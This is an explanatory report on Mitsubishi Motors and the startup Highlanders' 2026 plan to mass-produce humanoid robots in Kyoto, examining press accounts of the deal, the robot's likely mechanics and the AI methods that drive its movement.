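# Mitsubishi Motors' plan to mass-produce Highlanders humanoid robots from 2027

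## What Mitsubishi Motors and Highlanders announced

On July 9, 2026, the Japanese carmaker Mitsubishi Motors and Highlanders, a robotics startup from the University of Tokyo, announced that they would work together on humanoid robots and look into mass-producing them at Mitsubishi's plant in Kyoto. Production could start in early 2027. Mitsubishi intends to use the robots in its own factories first, and press reports give a target of about 1,000 robots a month. The companies signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a document that states what parties intend to do together, usually without binding them to do it. Two chief executives presented the plan in public, but much of the coverage doesn't distinguish between what was announced and what either company has committed to do.

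A humanoid robot has a human-like body, usually with two legs, two arms and hands. Factory aisles, stairs and hand tools already suit the human body, so a robot with roughly the same shape could take over a task without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Highlanders copied human fingers and feet so that its robot could press buttons and work pedals, according to *「日本発のヒューマノイドロボット」量産へ、三菱自動車とハイランダーズが協業 2027年中に1000台生産見込む* (2026), an account of the July 9 press conference by the Japanese motoring site Response.jp. Physical AI is AI that senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine. In a humanoid, this software uses data from cameras and other sensors to determine how the joints should move.

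### The two companies

Mitsubishi Motors is much the larger partner. Its sales in the year to March 2026 were about 2.9 trillion yen, according to its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2026), filed in June. Ordinary profit, a Japanese measure of profit before tax and one-off items, fell from 209 billion yen in the year to March 2024 to 98.6 billion the next year and 78.9 billion the year after. Takao Kato is both chairman and chief executive.

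Highlanders is tiny by comparison. Yokoyama (2026) reports in *すごいベンチャー【7】Highlanders／人型ロボットで工場の生産改善*, a profile in a business magazine's list of promising startups, that the company was founded in May 2023, is based in Tokyo's Toshima ward and has capital of 1 million yen. Yokoyama gives two staff figures, about 15 and about 35. The stated capital is a poor guide to how much the company has raised from investors, who include a carmaker. Japanese startups often raise early funds through instruments that turn into shares only later, and some reduce their stated capital for tax reasons.

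Highlanders' founder and chief executive, Hiroya Masuoka, was born in Osaka in 1994 and studied at Osaka University and then at the University of Tokyo's graduate school of science. He says he started the company because Japan is losing some 900,000 people a year, and without a response its industries will stop growing and its infrastructure will decay. In an interview with Mynavi News, *【 経営写 あの企業のTOPに注目 】Highlanders（ハイランダーズ）代表CEO・増岡宏哉* (October 2026), Masuoka said the company makes four-legged robots as well as humanoids and develops its own AI model, Kepler. Its newest four-legged robot, the HLQ EDGE, came out in September 2026 for jobs such as hauling heavy loads, inspection rounds and dealing with bears. Masuoka said all the technology is Japanese except for chips from the American company Nvidia.

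Masuoka also said that Highlanders is an AI developer, not a robot maker. To improve its AI, the company needs data from many robots at work, and the better AI then goes back into the robots. Masuoka called mass production a wall that Highlanders still has to get over. Mitsubishi knows how to build machines in volume and has empty buildings in Kyoto.

Mitsubishi Motors is a separate company from Mitsubishi Electric, which makes industrial robots and other factory-automation equipment. The two do business with each other (a Mitsubishi Electric subsidiary supplies control units for Mitsubishi Motors' hybrid cars), but their humanoid projects are separate. In March 2026, Mitsubishi Electric agreed to invest in a Chinese humanoid startup from Shenzhen (*中国の人型ロボットスタートアップ企業 Lumos Robotics Technology へ出資*, 2026). On October 21, it presented a system in which humanoids and computer-controlled machine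 tools divide up a machining job after an operator gives an instruction in ordinary language. It hopes to have the system in practical use in 2030, according to ASCII's *三菱電機、フィジカルAIでヒューマノイドと工作機械が連携する自動化システムを開発*.

At least one report, Electrek's *Mitsubishi joins the humanoid robot race*, seems to have confused Mitsubishi Motors with Mitsubishi Electric. It credited the carmaker with a global lead in automation and controls, which fairly describes Mitsubishi Electric. The mistake makes the Kyoto plan look safer than it is, because Mitsubishi Electric has made robots for decades, while Mitsubishi Motors is entering the business with a three-year-old partner.

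### From the investment to the signing

Mitsubishi Motors invested in Highlanders before the MOU. *Mitsubishi начнет выпускать до тысячи человекоподобных роботов в месяц* (2026), from the minor outlet Turkmenistan Live, dates the investment to May 2026. That date fits a statement Highlanders released on May 29 about mass-producing Japanese humanoids, because an automated summary of it, Washinmura's *Highlanders Launches Initiative for Mass Production of Domestic Humanoid Robots* (2026), already mentions the investment. Mitsubishi may have invested earlier, and the investment may only have become public then. Response.jp reported that neither company has disclosed the amount.

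In May, Highlanders said that it had begun an effort to develop, build and deploy humanoids within Japan, and it promised details of the robot and the production plan in the summer, according to a second summary, Washinmura's *Highlanders to Launch Mass Production of Domestic Humanoid Robots* (2026). By late May, it was public that the company wanted to mass-produce humanoids and that a carmaker was backing it. The July announcement added the factory and the starting date.

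The signing and announcement took place on Thursday, July 9, according to the industry data service MarkLines' *Mitsubishi Motors collaborates with startup Highlanders for mass production of humanoid robots*. Leggett (2026) covered the release in the trade press the same day in *Mitsubishi Motors and Highlanders partner on robotics for manufacturing*. A news agency photograph in Tuoi Tre News' *Mitsubishi motors to produce humanoid robots* (2026) shows Kato and Masuoka side by side in Tokyo that day.

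Some sources give other dates. The copy of Mitsubishi Motors (2026) released by the company's Canadian sales company has the dateline "Tokyo, Japan, July 8", probably because of the time difference. Tokyo is 13 hours ahead of Ontario in summer, so anything published in Tokyo before 1 p.m. on July 9 reaches the Canadian company's Ontario office on July 8. News On Japan's *Mitsubishi Announces AI Robot Mass Production*, published on July 11, dates the announcement to July 10. The press-release service JCN Newswire changed the dateline on its copy of Mitsubishi Motors (2026) to July 13 but kept the words "today announced".

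A second wave of coverage, much of it outside Japan, came in August. On August 5, Dexter's *Вместо двигателей — роботы* (2026) presented the plan to Russian readers as new. newmobility.news published *Mitsubishi turns engine factory into humanoid robot plant* (2026) on August 10, and Electrek published its article around the same time. These articles describe the plan announced on July 9, but people often date the announcement to August because many readers first learned of it from this coverage.

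### What the release commits the companies to

According to the release, the companies will "explore" two projects under the MOU, the joint development of humanoids for use in Mitsubishi's factories and the mass production of "Highlanders products" in Kyoto. Either project could succeed or fail separately. In joint development, the two companies would design a robot for car-making together. In mass production, as the release describes it, Mitsubishi would act like a contract manufacturer, building a robot that belongs to Highlanders. The release does not name that robot, but Response.jp identified it as N, a humanoid that Highlanders designed to take over tasks that people do in factories.

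The announcement is more definite about Mitsubishi's own factories. As a "first step", Mitsubishi "plans to utilize" humanoids at its manufacturing sites, where it will gather operating data and know-how and evaluate what further development and production might make sense. The companies will prepare for production "in parallel" rather than waiting for the results. If the line is to start in early 2027, they have six to nine months from the signing to do both, so few lessons from the factories could influence the design of the first production robots.

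The companies will "examine the feasibility" of starting production in early 2027, in currently unused buildings at the Kyoto plant. Mitsubishi brings to the study its experience in mass-production engineering, quality assurance, design for durability and safety, the joint control of mechanical and electronic parts, and running factories. The study could lead the companies to delay production or decide against it, and either outcome would be consistent with the release.

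Press reports soon dropped the conditional wording. Response.jp wrote in the body of its article that the companies were still considering an early start in 2027, but its first paragraph stated without qualification that production would begin. By July 10, Jiji Press' *Mitsubishi Motors to Produce Humanoid Robots* reported that production "is scheduled to begin" early in 2027. A month later, newmobility.news reported that an engine factory was becoming a robot plant.

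The release describes Mitsubishi as an existing investor that "plans to make additional investments", but gives no amount or date for them. The first investment and the signing are the only events in the text that had already happened. Mitsubishi's stake in the startup gives it a reason to want the study to come out well, but also a reason to describe the startup's prospects generously.

The two chief executives' statements differ slightly in emphasis. Masuoka looks ahead to "achieving mass production" of a Japanese humanoid. Kato describes Mitsubishi's role as using humanoids and "supporting the production" of Highlanders' products, and values the deal as a chance to learn a new technology and a new business. Kato's account is more modest than newmobility.news's report that Mitsubishi intends to become a robot manufacturer in its own right.

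The release contains no price, order, number of robots for Mitsubishi's factories, or terms for who would own a jointly developed design, all of which a production contract would normally settle. These omissions are not unusual for an MOU. Large companies commonly use MOUs to start exploring an idea publicly, and they can drop it later with little consequence beyond some embarrassment. Mitsubishi signed another in May, with the software company FPT Japan Holdings, to study working together on software.

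In the release, Mitsubishi also calls the deal "the first collaboration of its kind" between a carmaker and a humanoid developer to involve mass production. But six months earlier, the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, had already announced a plan to mass-produce humanoids in the US state of Georgia and use them in its car factories. Its goal was 30,000 a year by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). That is 2,500 a month, two and a half times the rate that the press reported for Kyoto.

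Mitsubishi's claim holds if "collaboration" means a deal between companies under separate ownership, since Hyundai is working with its own subsidiary. This reading is defensible but narrow, and it has no bearing on which carmaker is further along. Press reports added other firsts that are easy to mistake for the same claim. Response.jp described the first worldwide rollout of a humanoid from Japan, and Sing Tao Headline's *AI人形机械人｜三菱汽车启动日本首例量产 建立生产线目标每月1000台* (2026) described Japan's first mass production of humanoids.

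### Where 1,000 robots a month comes from

The release does not include the best-known figure in the story, 1,000 robots a month. Sing Tao Headline reported it within hours, at 9 p.m. Hong Kong time on July 9, saying the companies planned a production system that could make that many. Jiji's July 10 dispatch gave a "target output" of around 1,000 a month but no date for reaching it. On July 11, TMTPost's *三菱汽车将量产人形机器人，未来或考虑对外销售* described a planned monthly capacity of 1,000, using new equipment in idle space at the Kyoto plant. The figure most likely came from the press conference or a briefing around it, since several outlets published it so quickly.

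The reports differ on whether 1,000 robots a month is Mitsubishi's target output or its planned capacity. A target output means that Mitsubishi expects to make that many robots and presumably to find work for them, in its own factories or, later, with outside customers. Capacity is the number a plant could build, so planning for 1,000 a month determines the size of the line, which may then run well below that rate for years. Sing Tao Headline and TMTPost reported the figure as capacity, the weaker claim, from the start.

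Kyodo News, another Japanese news agency, gave the end of 2027 as the deadline for reaching 1,000 robots a month. humanoid.guide's *Mitsubishi Motors partners to mass produce humanoids in Japan* and Finance.ua's *Mitsubishi планує виробляти щомісяця тисячу роботів-гуманоїдів до кінця 2027 року* both relay its story. Kyodo's report probably dates from late July, since on July 26 the news site RYT9 published a Thai report that appears to draw on it.

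The deadline makes the figure easier to believe, because a new factory for a new kind of product needs time to reach full output, and Kyodo's version leaves most of a year between the first robot and the full rate. The Nation's *Mitsubishi Motors to mass-produce humanoid robots at Kyoto plant*, a longer version of the Jiji story, opens by saying that Mitsubishi plans to produce about 1,000 robots a month "from early 2027", which implies that the line would run at full speed from its first day.

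In August, reports moved further towards describing 1,000 robots a month as the plant's capacity. The site newmobility.news described that capacity as "eventually reaching up to 1,000 units a month". humanoid.guide's *Mitsubishi Plans Humanoid Robot Production in Kyoto for 2027*, which relays a report in Assembly Magazine, lists up to 1,000 a month as planned capacity and the first half of 2027 as the start of production. Jiji's July sentence had neither of the qualifiers "eventually" and "up to". It is hard to tell whether the companies or the journalists had become more careful.

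Response.jp gave a much lower figure than all of these accounts, and its report deserves attention because it covers the press conference itself in detail. The Japanese outlet wrote that the companies would start production early in 2027 and, by the middle or second half of that year, be set up to make 1,000 robots a *year*, one twelfth of the rate in the other accounts. Its headline says they expect to produce 1,000 during 2027.

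A slip is possible, since the Japanese words for "per year" and "per month" differ by a single character. Or the speakers may have given more than one milestone, such as 1,000 robots in the first year and a rate of 1,000 a month by the end of it, and the reporter may have combined them. The headline fits the second explanation well, because a production line that climbs slowly to 1,000 a month by December could easily have built about 1,000 robots in total by sometime in the autumn.

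According to Response.jp, Kato said that Japan has to cope with a shrinking population and pass on the know-how of its skilled workers, and that humanoids have great potential for both. Kato told Jiji that the robots could be used in various production tasks. Masuoka named two problems, the labor shortage and Japan's dependence on foreign-made automation, and told Kyodo that no Japanese company could yet compete with the world's best in physical AI. Masuoka also said that Highlanders aims to build 900,000 robots to make up for the 900,000 people Japan loses each year; at 1,000 robots a month, that would take 75 years.

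None of these reports attributes the monthly figure to a named speaker. Highlanders' chief technology officer, Uehara, also spoke on July 9, and the business blogger Imaizumi (2026) worked from a transcript of those remarks in *三菱自動車と提携したハイランダーズが日本のフィジカルAIを根底から変えるNVIDIA高速開発手法の詳細（関係者向け）*. Imaizumi wrote on July 12 that the companies had announced production on a scale of 1,000 a month. Because Imaizumi had the transcript, this gives the monthly figure some support, but not strong support. Imaizumi prepared the post partly with an AI research tool and is not neutral, since he or she also urges the Japanese government to put its entire planned 10.5 trillion yen investment in physical AI into Highlanders' approach.

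The monthly figure is much more likely to be correct. Several outlets, including Japan's two main news agencies, reported it on the first day or soon after, and only one gave the number as annual. It was probably a goal that someone from the companies stated orally. The production line would reach that rate around the end of 2027 if the feasibility study goes well.

### The position in late 2026

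In the Mynavi interview, published on October 21, Masuoka said that Highlanders and Mitsubishi were still working towards joint development and mass production, and that they expected to ship the first mass-produced robots around April 2027. The July release had given "early 2027" as the start of production. Shipping in April would require production to start in the first months of the year, so by Masuoka's account the schedule had not slipped as of October.

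Masuoka did not mention a binding contract, a second investment from Mitsubishi or the result of the feasibility study, and as far as news coverage shows, neither company had announced any of them by then. The April date is Highlanders' expectation, and Highlanders has more to gain than Mitsubishi by sounding confident. Mitsubishi would have to fit out the buildings and run the line, and in its July release it had agreed only to study whether production could start in early 2027.

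## The robot's body

The robot planned for Kyoto is almost certainly N, the fourth generation of Highlanders' humanoids, although some reports name another Highlanders robot, HL Human. N is about 1.75 meters tall and weighs about 75 kilograms, roughly the build of an adult man. It has five-fingered hands, cameras, microphones and onboard computers, according to newmobility.news. Press coverage doesn't include how much N can lift or how long it can work, but basic mechanics and published figures for other humanoids narrow the possible range for both.

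### N or HL Human

The companies' release, Mitsubishi Motors (2026), does not name a model, so the evidence that Mitsubishi will mass-produce N comes from press reports. Response.jp names N as the robot that Mitsubishi will put to work in Kyoto, but its passage on production mentions only the humanoid that Highlanders is developing. The reported size suggests that this humanoid is also N. News On Japan, relaying the television network FNN, reports that the robots Mitsubishi will make in Kyoto are 175 centimeters tall and weigh 75 kilograms, the same as N. The two-legged robot that Mitsubishi showed reporters at its Tokyo office in July was also 175 centimeters tall, according to AFMA's *Mitsubishi to use humanoid robots in factories by 2027*.

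The case for HL Human is weak. Electrek, crediting the site Interesting Engineering, called it the flagship and gave it 19 degrees of freedom and "high-output electric actuators". The Indonesian newspaper JawaPos repeated Electrek's description in *Mitsubishi Masuk Balapan Robot Humanoid, Targetkan Produksi 1.000 Unit per Bulan* (2026), so the two articles amount to one source. Neither gives a height or weight to compare with the robot on show in Tokyo. N may share parts with HL Human, but HL Human's figures are not a reliable guide to N's.

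Press coverage of both robots still leaves out most of what a factory engineer would want to know. The website humanoid.guide made the same complaint about the magazine report it was relaying.

| | N | HL Human |
|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | About 1.75 m, 75 kg | Not reported |
| Degrees of freedom | Not reported | 19 |
| Actuators | Not reported | Electric; no figure for turning force |
| Hands | Five fingers; strength not reported | Not reported |
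| Sensors | Cameras, microphones | Not reported |
| Payload, runtime, walking speed | Not reported | Not reported |
| Main source | newmobility.news | Electrek |

### What the joint count means

A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a joint can move. An elbow has one, and a shoulder has three, since it can swing the arm forward, raise it sideways and twist it. An arm needs at least six to bring its hand to any point within reach at any angle. A human arm has seven, and the spare one lets the elbow move out of the way while the hand stays put.

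HL Human's 19 joints are not many for a whole body. The H1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, also has 19. Humanoid Hub's *Unitree H1* lists five in each leg and four in each arm, which leaves one for the waist and none for fingers. An arm with four joints can reach a part but can't freely turn it to fit a slot. If HL Human's joints are divided in a similar way, any working fingers would need joints beyond the 19.

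N, with its five-fingered hands, probably has well over 19 degrees of freedom in all. T-HR3, a humanoid that Toyota launched in 2017, also weighed 75 kilograms and had 32 degrees of freedom excluding its fingers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Toyota Gets Back Into Humanoid Robots With New T-HR3*. Makers differ on whether to include the hands in the count, so a higher advertised total doesn't always mean a more capable arm.

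### From motor to limb

An actuator is the unit that moves a joint. In most humanoids it consists of an electric motor, a reducer, sensors and electronics. Current in the motor's coils creates a magnetic field that turns the shaft. A small motor spins too fast and too weakly to drive a shoulder directly, so the reducer, a set of gears, lowers the speed and increases the turning force. The sensors measure the joint's angle and often the force on it, and the electronics adjust the current until the limb moves as the software commanded.

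Turning force, or torque, is measured in newton-meters, the force in newtons times its distance from the joint in meters. If a robot holds a 3 kg part straight out, 0.6 meters from its shoulder, gravity pulls on the part with about 29 newtons, so the shoulder has to supply 29 × 0.6, or about 18 newton-meters. A motor that produces 0.5 newton-meters at 3,000 turns a minute could supply this through a 50-to-1 reducer. If friction reduces the torque by a fifth, 20 newton-meters reach the arm, which can turn at up to 60 turns a minute.

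That leaves almost no torque for the arm itself. A 4-kilogram arm with its center of mass halfway along its length would add another 12 newton-meters, and each extra kilogram in the hand would add 6. Accelerating the part upward would take still more. Holding the part closer, at 0.3 meters from the shoulder, would halve the torque it requires. A payload figure for N would therefore mean little without the reach at which Highlanders measured it.

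Heat sets a second limit. A motor draws current even when it is only holding a part still, and the heat in its coils rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. Researchers at the University of Tokyo, where Highlanders began, once dealt with this by water-cooling the motors in a pair of robot legs. They could then run up to 125 amps through each motor, about 17 times its air-cooled rating, and the knee reached 350 newton-meters of torque, according to Sonny Dreams' *Jouhou System Kougaku (JSK)*. No report connects N's actuators with that work.

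Gearing also makes a limb harder to push back. When a geared arm bumps into something, the impact has to spin the motor through the reducer, which multiplies the motor's effective inertia by the square of the gear ratio. That is a factor of 2,500 at 50 to 1, but only 100 at 10 to 1. An arm with the lower ratio gives way much more easily, but it needs a bigger motor or more current to lift the same part, and a heavier motor in the elbow adds to the load on the shoulder.

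Designers have tried several ways around this. The robot maker Arobot leaves the reducer out of its humanoid and uses motors that push in a straight line, which it says gives finer control of force and more natural contact with people (Arobot, *Humanoid Robot, ALICE4*). Hydraulic actuators are strong and tolerate impacts well (Tokyo Tech News, *New hydraulic actuator will make robots tougher*, 2018), but most robots use electric motors. A designer can also keep the gears, add force sensors and have software relax the joint on contact, though the software can react only after the sensors register the blow. Electrek's phrase "high-output" isn't enough to tell which of these compromises Highlanders made in HL Human, and there is not even a description like that for N.

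### Balance on two legs

A robot can stand still as long as its center of mass is above the area its feet cover. On two legs, that area is small and the center of mass is high. If N's weight is distributed like a person's, its center of mass is about a meter up, and a small uncorrected lean almost triples every third of a second. N's software generates about 100 movements a second when N walks, according to Response.jp, so it has about 30 chances to correct the lean in that time.

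A robot makes its gentlest balance corrections with its ankles. Pressing down with its toes or heels shifts the point where the ground pushes back, which tips it upright again. This works only while that point stays under the sole. Unitree's H1 weighs 47 kilograms and has a peak ankle torque of about 59 newton-meters, enough to move the point about 13 centimeters from the ankle when the robot stands on one foot. After a harder shove, a robot has to bend at the hips, swing its arms or take a step. Walking is a series of such steps, in which the body starts to fall forward and the next foot catches it.

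The robot needs to sense its own motion, so Arobot's humanoid has a sensor for rotation and acceleration in its body and contact sensors in its feet. Surena IV, an older Iranian robot, used force sensors under its soles to adjust the angle and position of each foot on uneven ground, but it walked at only 0.7 kilometers an hour, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iran Unveils Its Most Advanced Humanoid Robot Yet*. Walking has improved since then. Tien Kung, a 1.7-meter Chinese humanoid, stays stable at 10 kilometers an hour, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH’s full-size research-grade humanoid robot to hit market in Q2* (2025).

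Most humanoids still walk with bent knees, as the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *Firm unveils straight-knee walking robot* (2025) notes. A bent leg can immediately lengthen or shorten to correct the robot's height, while a straight leg can only shorten. But when the knee is bent, its motor has to support the body constantly. If a 75 kg robot stands on one leg with its weight acting 10 centimeters behind the knee, the knee has to supply roughly 70 newton-meters, four times the shoulder torque needed for the 3 kg part. In a straight leg, the structure carries most of that load, so the motor has to supply much less torque. The Dobot Atom, the robot in the Shenzhen report, walks with straight knees.

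### Hands

Hands are harder to build than legs because everything has to fit into so little space. If a fingertip 9 centimeters from the knuckle presses with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag, the knuckle needs 4.5 newton-meters of torque. That is a quarter of the shoulder's load in the earlier example, and it has to come from a joint about 2 centimeters wide. Strong gearing can supply it, but friction in the gears masks the light touches the hand has to feel to place a small screw. Moving the motors into the forearm and pulling the fingers with tendons frees up space, but tendons stretch and wear.

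Honda has published unusually complete figures for its own robot hand, which it brought to a robotics event in Tokyo in May 2026 (Honda's *Humanoids Summit 2026*). Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* has 16 driven joints and can press with up to 50 newtons at a fingertip for 150 seconds. It has force sensors in the fingertips and 288 channels of touch sensing across the fingers and palm. Honda has shown it threading a needle and tightening a small screw. When a finger hits an obstacle at 1.23 meters a second, the hand detects the impact and switches control mode to absorb it.

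The endurance figures are the most useful for judging a factory robot. Honda's hand has completed more than 450,000 test cycles. A worker who grips something every ten seconds makes 2,880 grips in an eight-hour shift, so the test equals about 156 shifts, or seven months of five-day weeks. Only 24,000 of those cycles, or a little over eight shifts, involved lifting a 5 kg weight, so even this well-documented hand has a short public record under heavy loads. It may last much longer, since Honda reports cycles completed rather than cycles to failure.

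Another approach is to make repairs quick. *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2* describes a 2026 hand with 20 degrees of freedom that drives its joints without tendons or linkages and lets a user replace a finger by undoing a few screws. Its developers rate it for a 15 kg payload. There are no comparable figures for N's hands, only the finger count and reports that they can grasp and carry objects.

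### Batteries

Humanoid Hub lists the H1 with a 0.864 kilowatt-hour battery and a runtime of 1.5 to 2 hours, so the robot uses about 430 to 580 watts on average. N weighs 60% more. If its power use rises in proportion, it would need about 700 to 900 watts, which adds up to 5.5 to 7.4 kilowatt-hours over an eight-hour shift. At 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a reasonable figure for a lithium-ion pack, a battery that size would weigh 28 to 37 kilograms.

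N weighs 75 kilograms, so the battery would make up a third to a half of its weight. A two-hour battery would weigh a more manageable 7 to 9 kilograms. The Japanese seller RobotBank also lists a battery life of about two hours for one of its humanoids. N could run longer than these robots if it spends most of its shift standing at a bench, or shorter if it lifts all day. Unless Highlanders has found a much more efficient design, Mitsubishi will have to swap batteries several times a shift, charge the robots during breaks, or buy extra robots to cover for those that are charging.

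### Legs or wheels, hands or grippers

Highlanders put the cameras and audio equipment in N's face, partly so that the robot can wear clothes, according to Response.jp. The economic argument for a human shape applies to jobs that change often or involve irregular objects, where special machines would cost too much. Kawada Technologies, a Japanese construction company, is developing a full-body humanoid for the same reason. Báo Xây dựng's *Kawada Technologies advances development of humanoid robots to address labor shortages* gives the example of sorting and moving reusable parts for bridge-building, where the volume of work is too small to justify dedicated machinery. A conventional robot is still better for welding the same joint on thousands of car bodies, as newmobility.news points out.

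But a robot can have two arms without having legs. AgiBot's A2-W has arms with seven degrees of freedom each, a waist that rises and tilts, and a four-wheeled base that turns on the spot and moves sideways. Canada Satellite, a reseller, says a user can set it up within a day (*AgiBot A2-W Flexible Manufacturing Wheeled Humanoid Robot*). A wheeled robot doesn't use power to stay upright, while a two-legged robot may fall if its power fails. A heavy battery low in the base also makes a wheeled robot steadier. Kawada's own group sells a two-armed factory robot for small and varying batches (Kawada Robotics' *All-In-One Dual Arm Robot*), so even a company developing a walking humanoid doesn't think every such job needs one.

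A two-jaw gripper has few parts to break, and it is enough for picking up a component of known shape and setting it down. Five fingers become worthwhile when the robot has to pull the trigger of a power tool or handle many different parts without changing grippers. In a car factory, good hands are easier to justify than legs, because the floors are mostly flat and legs help only where there are steps, pedals or gaps too narrow for a wheeled base. Neither Mitsubishi Motors nor Highlanders has publicly identified such obstacles on the Kyoto line.

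Legs make more sense for Highlanders than for Mitsubishi, its first customer. Washinmura reports that Highlanders has tested its robots in defense, infrastructure, logistics and telecommunications as well as in factories. Some of those workplaces have stairs and rough ground, and Highlanders hopes to build a single model in large numbers, so it would want that model to work in all of them. Mitsubishi would then be paying for legs that its factory may hardly need.

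## How AI turns images and instructions into movement

Highlanders has disclosed the general design of its AI but no success rates. Its AI model, Kepler, includes a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next around the robot. The company also trains its robots to move in simulation. Most of the rest of this section describes methods common among laboratories and robot makers, and N may work differently in the details.

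### What Highlanders has disclosed

The fullest account of Kepler is in Imaizumi's post, most of which is an AI-written report. According to the post, version 1.0 of Kepler has 10 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. It describes an upper layer that interprets the instruction and camera images and makes a rough plan once a second, and a lower layer that runs 100 times a second and handles balance, contact forces and quick avoidance. Response.jp also reported a rate of 100 times a second for walking, so that figure is fairly reliable, but the others are less so.

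Humanoid.Guide's product catalogue *Welcome, KEPLER!* describes planning and fast control as parts of a single model, which Highlanders trains on simulation, teleoperation (a person controlling a robot remotely) and the experience of robots at work. The catalogue rates Kepler 9 out of 10 but cites no test.

N's computers are probably too slow to run the whole model 100 times a second. The standard one is Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, according to Imaizumi, and the more powerful Jetson Thor is optional. A computer running an ordinary network of 10 billion parameters has to read all of them from memory for each output, which is about 10 gigabytes at one byte each. The Orin NX reads roughly 100 gigabytes a second, enough for ten outputs, and Thor could produce fewer than 30 a second. The fast layer is therefore probably a much smaller network, whether or not Highlanders counts it as part of Kepler.

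Masuoka told Mynavi News in October that N has 31 degrees of freedom in its body, while Imaizumi's report gives 29 without the fingers. By either count, the AI has to command about 30 joints at every step, in addition to the fingers.

Highlanders has said more about how its four-legged robot, the HLQ EDGE, walks. The robot maps the ground ahead with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. Its AI uses that map and the state of the robot's body to predict what will happen next and adjust where the feet land, according to ASCII's *予測モデルAIを搭載した可搬重量60kgの産業用4足歩行ロボット*. The robot can climb stairs and jump gaps. Its peak joint torque is 330 newton-meters, the same figure Imaizumi's report gives for N, so the two robots may share actuators. If they do, some of what Highlanders learns about simulating one would carry over to the other, although balancing on two legs is harder.

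Highlanders' project to align car parts in factories is one of 13 state-backed AI projects selected by NEDO, Japan's agency for energy and industrial technology. According to NEDO's summary, the company will develop a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It will pair this with a "physical-state world model" that predicts contact force, slipping, excess pressure and loss of posture. Highlanders will then test the system on parts that were not in its training data.

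Mitsubishi intends to put robots into its Kyoto factory from the middle of 2027, according to Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business magazine. That is almost two years before Highlanders expects to deploy this alignment system. The project has funding for fiscal 2026 and 2027, followed by trials with customers in fiscal 2028 and the first deployments in Japan in fiscal 2029, which starts in April of that year. NEDO's summary also says the company will develop a new humanoid for car-making, so the system may first appear on a robot other than N.

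### From an instruction to a moving hand

Mitsubishi's Kato named engine assembly as the first candidate for the robots because the work is done with the hands, Toyo Keizai reported. If a worker told a humanoid to put a steel pin into a hole at the corner of an engine block, most current systems would divide the job roughly as follows.

| Layer | What it receives | What it produces | Typical updates per second | Highlanders' figure |
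|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Camera images | A numerical description of the scene | 10 to 30 | Not reported |
| VLA or planner | Scene, instruction, joint angles | A short sequence of movements, or a plan | 1 to 10 | 1, for planning |
| Whole-body controller | Planned movement, joint and balance sensors | A target angle for each joint | 50 to 500 | About 100 |
| Motor electronics | Target and measured angles | Current in each motor | 1,000 or more | Not reported |

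Developers divide the work between models differently. The Chinese company Galaxea released a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a world model and a whole-body control model as separate products in June 2026, according to ifeng.com's *刚刚，星海图甩出具身智能全家桶* (2026).

A neural network first divides each image into small squares, often a few hundred, and turns each square into a list of numbers describing what it shows and what surrounds it. The words of the instruction become similar lists, so later parts of the network can link "hole" to the squares that show one. If a camera image 640 pixels wide covers 60 centimeters of the workbench, each pixel spans about a millimeter. The pin may fit the hole with only a few hundredths of a millimeter to spare, so camera images can guide it to the rim but not into the hole. NEDO gives the same reason in its summary for adding touch to Highlanders' model.

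The VLA combines the scene with the instruction and the current joint angles. Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* describes such models as combining sight, understanding and movement. Many of them start from a network that has already learned to connect pictures with text, so a robot can often respond to a word that never appeared in its own training. The model usually outputs a chunk of movement. For a robot with 31 joints, one second of motion at 50 steps a second is a grid of 1,550 numbers.

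If a VLA updates five times a second, the hand moves on old information between updates. At 30 centimeters a second, the hand travels 6 centimeters in that time. That is acceptable while the arm crosses open space, but much too far when the pin touches metal.

In the meantime, the whole-body controller reads the joint and balance sensors, calculates a correction and sends each joint a new target. When N holds a 3 kg part 0.6 meters in front of it, the part alone moves the combined center of mass forward by a little over 2 centimeters, so the legs and hips have to lean back as the arm reaches out.

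The electronics in each joint then turn the target into torque, usually with a rule that acts like a spring and a damper:

torque = k × (target angle − measured angle) − d × joint speed

Here k sets the stiffness and d the damping. With k at 100 newton-meters per radian, a joint 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target gets 10 newton-meters of torque. A high k makes the arm accurate in free space. A lower k works better for the last few millimeters of insertion, because the edge of the hole can then push the pin sideways into place instead of jamming it.

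Before the robot moves, a world model can predict the results of several possible movements so that the system can pick the one with the best predicted result. Kempner Institute researcher Yilun Du and his collaborators built a version that makes its predictions as video. For the pin, predicting force would be more useful than predicting video, because a jammed pin and a seated pin can look almost the same. Highlanders' "physical-state" model is a sensible answer to that problem, if the company can make it accurate.

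### Learning from demonstrations

Robots learn most hand skills by imitation. In teleoperation, a person moves a pair of control arms, or wears a headset and gloves, and the robot copies the movements. A computer records the camera images, the sensor readings and the operator's commands many times a second. Matsuo Lab, a University of Tokyo group, ran a public trial of remotely controlled service robots at a Tokyo science museum in July and August 2025 (Matsuo Lab, 2025).

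The network then learns to predict the operator's command from the recorded situation. In its simplest form, training minimizes this loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ, ℓᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

For each of n recorded moments, oᵢ is what the sensors measured, ℓᵢ is the instruction and aᵢ is the operator's movement. π_θ is the network with parameters θ. The loss is the average squared difference between the network's movement and the operator's, and training changes θ a little at a time to reduce it.

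Squared error has a flaw when people do the same job in different ways. If half the operators carry the pin around the left of a bolt and half around the right, the movement with the smallest average error goes straight into the bolt. Many recent VLAs avoid this by learning to turn random noise into a plausible movement. In one common method, flow matching, the training program mixes a demonstrated movement a with noise z in a random proportion s, giving x = s·a + (1 − s)·z. The network v_θ learns the direction from the noise to the demonstration:

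L(θ) = average of ‖v_θ(x, s, o, ℓ) − (a − z)‖²

In use, the robot starts from new random noise and adjusts it in a few small steps, following the learned direction. Depending on the noise, the robot goes left or right, but seldom in between.

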